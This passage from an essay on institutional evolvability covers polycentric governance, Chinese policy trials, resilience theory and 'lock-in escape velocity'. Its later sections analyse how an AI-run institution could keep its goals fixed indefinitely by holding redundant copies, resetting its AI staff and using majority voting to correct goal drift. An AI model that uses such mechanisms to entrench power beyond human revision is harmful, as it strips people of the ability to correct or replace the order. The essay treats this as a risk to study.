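Polycentric governance has more than one decision-making centre. The centres are formally independent but take account of one another by competing, cooperating or asking a shared authority to settle disputes. One example is a metropolitan area with a city council, several suburban governments and a regional water authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that such systems adapt well. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she wrote that each centre can use local knowledge and learn from the others' trials and errors.

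Reformers in the mid-twentieth century thought that American cities had too many small governments and should merge them. Studies of California's water industry in the 1960s provided the first evidence against this view, finding that many public and private agencies had organised water supplies productively without a clear hierarchy. Ostrom and her colleagues then studied policing. They never found a large police department that gave its neighbourhoods better direct service than smaller departments in the same metropolitan area. In a study of 80 such areas, departments rarely duplicated one another's work. But for some shared services, such as crime laboratories and radio communication, areas with only a few providers were more efficient.

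Ostrom applied the same reasoning to climate change. She argued that waiting for a global treaty wastes time, and that many ways to cut emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower heating bills. But she asked whether separate efforts would lead to inconsistent policies, free riding and leakage, such as a factory moving to another state to avoid carbon rules. She thought polycentric governance also needed larger units to deal with local tyrants and places that don't contribute.

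The police studies show that many centres can deliver a service well, but not that they adapt well. *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* (Baldwin, McGinnis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 empirical studies and examined 112 of them in depth. About half of the 112 assessed performance. Many of these found better adaptation or more sustainable use of resources, though sometimes only where the centres had effective ways to coordinate. Others found that polycentric arrangements failed, adapted badly or shifted burdens onto outsiders. Several studies in poorer countries raised the concern that reforms meant to create more centres had weakened the authority of the local people who depended on a forest or fishery. In European water management, wider participation sometimes made decisions more legitimate but also slower and more expensive.

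Most of the studies covered two years or less, which is long enough to see whether agencies cooperate but too short to see whether a system learns from its mistakes. Baldwin and colleagues also had to give up a systematic comparison of cases, because in many papers it was unclear which causes and effects were being studied. The claim that polycentric governance adapts better in the long run is therefore largely untested.

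When many bodies share a decision, any of them may be able to block it, and voters may not know whom to blame. Powerful groups have the resources to take part everywhere and can create new forums that suit them. *Enabling climate action* warns that polycentric systems may entrench capture by elites unless something balances power within them. *Social Ecological Dynamics of Catchment Resilience* describes a comparative study of flood management in which neither top-down direction nor pressure from below was enough. The right balance between the two shifted over time, so a fixed division of powers could become an obstacle.

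### China's policy trials

Deliberate policy trials offer a more direct test, because governments often record what they tried, where they tried it and whether they adopted it. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. On average, a trial lasted 2.25 years and expanded in more than two waves. The central government eventually made 53.9% of the policies national. Most of the others stopped without an official cancellation.

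This is an impressive amount of variation, and most failures did limited harm. For example, a scheme to insure farmers against catastrophes began in 2017 and ran in 14 provinces but was never extended to the others, so they never had to undo it. The weakness was in how the government judged the results.

The central planning commission wanted trial sites to represent the country. Representative sites would have been richer than other places in about half of the trials, but the chosen sites were richer in 80.7%. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to conflicting incentives within the government. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers favoured provinces where they had worked. When a province gained such a connection to a minister, it received 28.8% more trials from that ministry.

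Local politicians also tried unusually hard to make the trials succeed, spending about 5% more on the relevant policy area, such as farming or health. When a policy became national, places that had not taken part in the trial did not increase their spending in this way. The central government therefore often copied a policy without the money and effort that had helped it work.

Chance events also misled the central government. Some counties received windfalls from selling land for development, and these windfalls depended on the counties' terrain and on national interest rates. A windfall that doubled a trial county's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national, although it had no bearing on the policy's merit. The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), likewise concludes that the central government did not interpret the results with full sophistication.

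A policy trial can mislead when its sites are not representative. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 Chinese counties began to deal directly with their provincial governments on budgets, bypassing the level in between. The first counties were much richer than average, and later ones were poorer. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and that its net effect would have been about zero if the whole country had adopted it. A trial that ended with the first counties would therefore have looked like a success. The government did not adopt the reform nationally.

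China's trials took place under a central authority that decided which policies would spread. In a federation such as the United States, states can experiment and copy one another without permission. Wang and Yang cite research by DellaVigna and Kim that found only a limited bias of this kind among the states that adopt new policies first. Results from those states may therefore be a better guide for the rest of the country, but this doesn't show that other states copy the policies that work. They may prefer policies from states with similar politics, or policies that a well-funded lobby promotes.

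### Planning before disaster

People also differ from bacteria in that they can prepare for something that has never happened to them. *Governance in the Face of Extreme Events* (Levin, Anderies and colleagues, 2022) uses evolution as a guide to government but stresses that natural selection cannot build a defence against a type of danger that no ancestor faced. The immune system can fight germs it has never met, but it evolved because germs of many kinds had attacked the body's ancestors.

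Levin and colleagues rank evolved responses in six levels. At the first, an animal changes its behaviour, which takes seconds and is easy to reverse. At the highest, whole populations change genetically, which is slow, takes a lot of resources and is hard to undo. Levin and colleagues conclude that societies also need a range of responses, so that they can deal with a small flood cheaply and save drastic changes for when nothing else will work. They add a seventh level, unique to humans, in which a society foresees a danger and changes its institutions in advance.

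Even learning from a single disaster can be faster than evolution, because people can change their practices without waiting for the careless to fail and the careful to replace them. In the 1930s, drought and wind stripped the soil from farms on the American Great Plains, where farmers had invested too little in preventing erosion. Prevention required cooperation across whole regions, so the government created soil conservation districts to organise it. Droughts of comparable size in the 1950s and 1970s caused little erosion.

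A rule can also spread because people foresee harm. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and banned trade in them between members and non-members, which gave every country a strong reason to join before the damage got worse. But a trade ban could spread a harmful rule just as well, so how fast an institution spreads is no evidence that it is good.

### Who benefits from adaptation

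In 2015 Lennart Olsson and other social scientists criticised resilience theory for hiding conflict and power. The problem begins when the theory treats a society as one system that either copes or fails. Suppose a port city recovers from a flood within two years, but landlords use the rebuilding to evict their poorest tenants. A measure of the city's output would record a full recovery. The tenants would describe it differently, and might have voted for another plan if asked.

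Resilience scholars have acknowledged this issue. Walker and colleagues had already accepted that resilience can protect an undesirable order. Levin and his co-authors, who include leading resilience scholars such as Walker, Carpenter and Folke, discuss how powerful interests block reform by misleading the public, delaying legislation and challenging new laws in court. They also point out that extreme events often hurt poor and marginalised people most, and that any large change creates winners and losers.

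This reply shows that the theory can account for power, but it treats power mainly as an obstacle to changes that society needs. People also disagree about which changes are needed. A dam may protect a city but flood a village, and no measure of resilience can settle whether the city should build it. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that people will contest the definition of the public good.

*Emergence, institutionalization and renewal* (2016) uses panarchy to argue that disturbances can trigger a reorganisation of environmental governance. Levin and colleagues cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that crises can break the hold of vested interests, but they also recall that the Russian revolution replaced a deeply flawed regime with one that was perhaps worse. A crisis gives an advantage to whoever is best organised at the time, and in Brack that would probably be the security services.

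### One civilization

The bacteria kept evolving because a copy of a surviving lineage replaced each lineage that died out. Similarly, a province or country that fails may adopt a neighbour's constitution, but a global civilization has no neighbour to copy.

A single system can still change over time, but its survival is weak evidence that the changes were good. Levin and colleagues note that selection among whole ecosystems works largely by removing unstable combinations, which they describe as "elimination rather than adaptation". The ecosystems that remain are stable, whether or not they are good for anything living in them. The same process among political orders would favour lock-in. Suppose a civilization keeps changing its institutions, but each century brings a 2% chance of settling into an order it can never leave. After 5,000 years, the chance that it has done so is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰),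 even if hardly anyone would have chosen that order.

The level at which people experiment matters. They can try different school systems in different towns and recover from the bad ones, but they cannot do the same with a world government, or with the first rules for claiming resources in space if the winners can keep what they take. For such decisions, a society has to rely on argument and foresight, or make the first attempt temporary.

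### Lock-in escape velocity

However, temporary power can become permanent. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those to secure forty more, and so on. Society could therefore pass a point of no return before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

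Some arithmetic shows why growing terms matter. Suppose the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each term:

- If every term lasts ten years, they have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years, because they have to survive 100 terms (0.95¹⁰⁰).
- If each term is twice as long as the one before, they need to survive only seven terms, and the chance is about 70%.
- If the risk also halves with each term, they have about a 90% chance of never losing power. All their future risks, from 5% downwards, add up to only 10%.

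Advanced AI could help produce such falling risks by letting an institution pass on its goals with almost no errors. Copying errors supply new variation in nature, and governments can change in a similar way because new officials may not share the founders' aims. An institution run by AI could keep many copies of its founding goals, compare them and correct any errors. It could regularly reset its AI staff to a tested version, and have an unchanged copy of the original system judge each new situation. If it also had no military rival, it might pursue the same goals for millions of years.

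Suppose five AI systems vote on every important decision, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of drifting from its original goals. If the institution repairs any that drift at the end of each year, a majority will drift in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. But the calculation fails if one persuasive argument or design flaw can change all five together. The larger claim also depends on building AI that reliably pursues its owners' intended goals, and it is about what might be possible, not what is likely. Still, the analogy with evolution could fail completely, because an institution that copies itself perfectly and has no competitors would stop evolving.

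MacAskill thinks the same dynamic could also lead to good outcomes. The country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month, which is far easier to agree on than a pause of decades. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need more time and extend the pause. A global convention could also adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Each decision would draw on better information than the last, including advice from more capable AI.

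In a reply to the essay, Jacob Watts pointed out that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could itself slide gradually into lock-in. The two processes look alike from outside, but they differ in who can refuse the next extension and whether refusing gets harder each time. Countries keep that choice if a temporary constitution lapses unless most of them renew it, but they may have only a formal right to refuse if it stays in force until most of them agree to end it and its officials control the armies.

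Existing AI rules show that ease of revision isn't enough either. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, found that all four major frameworks they examined include mechanisms for revision. The US standards agency calls its framework for managing AI risk a "living document", and the European Union can amend key parts of its AI Act without rewriting the whole law. But none of the mechanisms specifies what information should lead to a change. President Trump's revocation of his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 shows that the order was reversible, but not that anyone had compared its results with those of an alternative.

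AI could help with such comparisons by making institutional trials cheaper. Software could draft twenty versions of a housing law, check each against existing statutes, choose trial sites that resemble the whole country, and adjust the results for windfalls. As with the redesign of modules, cheaper testing would make more experiments worthwhile. But it would not remove the main causes of bias in China's trials, where politicians and ministers had their own reasons for choosing particular sites, and it would not make the effects of a pension reform appear sooner.

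### Counting independent jurisdictions

The number of jurisdictions that can make their own rules can badly overstate how many experiments are taking place, though it is an obvious and easily measured proxy for institutional evolvability. Suppose any new rule for AI has a 5% chance of working well. If forty countries each devise their own rule independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If they take their rules from four AI advisers instead, there are only four attempts, and the chance falls to 19%. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures in systems built on the same underlying models may be connected, so even four advisers might not provide four independent attempts.

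Copying the same country does less harm than consulting the same adviser if the copiers wait to see how the rule works. A country that watches its neighbour's rule for five years before copying it can learn from the results. If forty countries ask the same AI model for advice in the same week, they may adopt the same rule before anyone has seen it work. Similar laws can therefore be a sign of either successful learning or a lack of variation, and distinguishing the two requires knowing when and why each country adopted them.

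Comparing the wording of laws could give a rough measure of how much policies differ. Wang and Yang measured how similar the documents of local governments in the same trial were, and researchers could do this for countries that use AI to draft legislation. But the Chinese politicians with the most to gain from promotion wrote the most distinctive documents, possibly to get noticed, so different wording may conceal nearly identical policies. Researchers would learn more by recording how often a government has rejected its adviser's proposal or dropped a leader's rule after bad results.

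Even a large number of real experiments would not distinguish Arden from Brack. Brack's rulers could order hundreds of trials in its provinces, choose the sites fairly and measure the results well. They would then spread the rules that tightened their control and end the rest. In Arden, a province could keep a rule that the national government disliked, and voters elsewhere could demand the same rule. A record of trials would be evidence of optionality only if it included who could start, copy and stop them.
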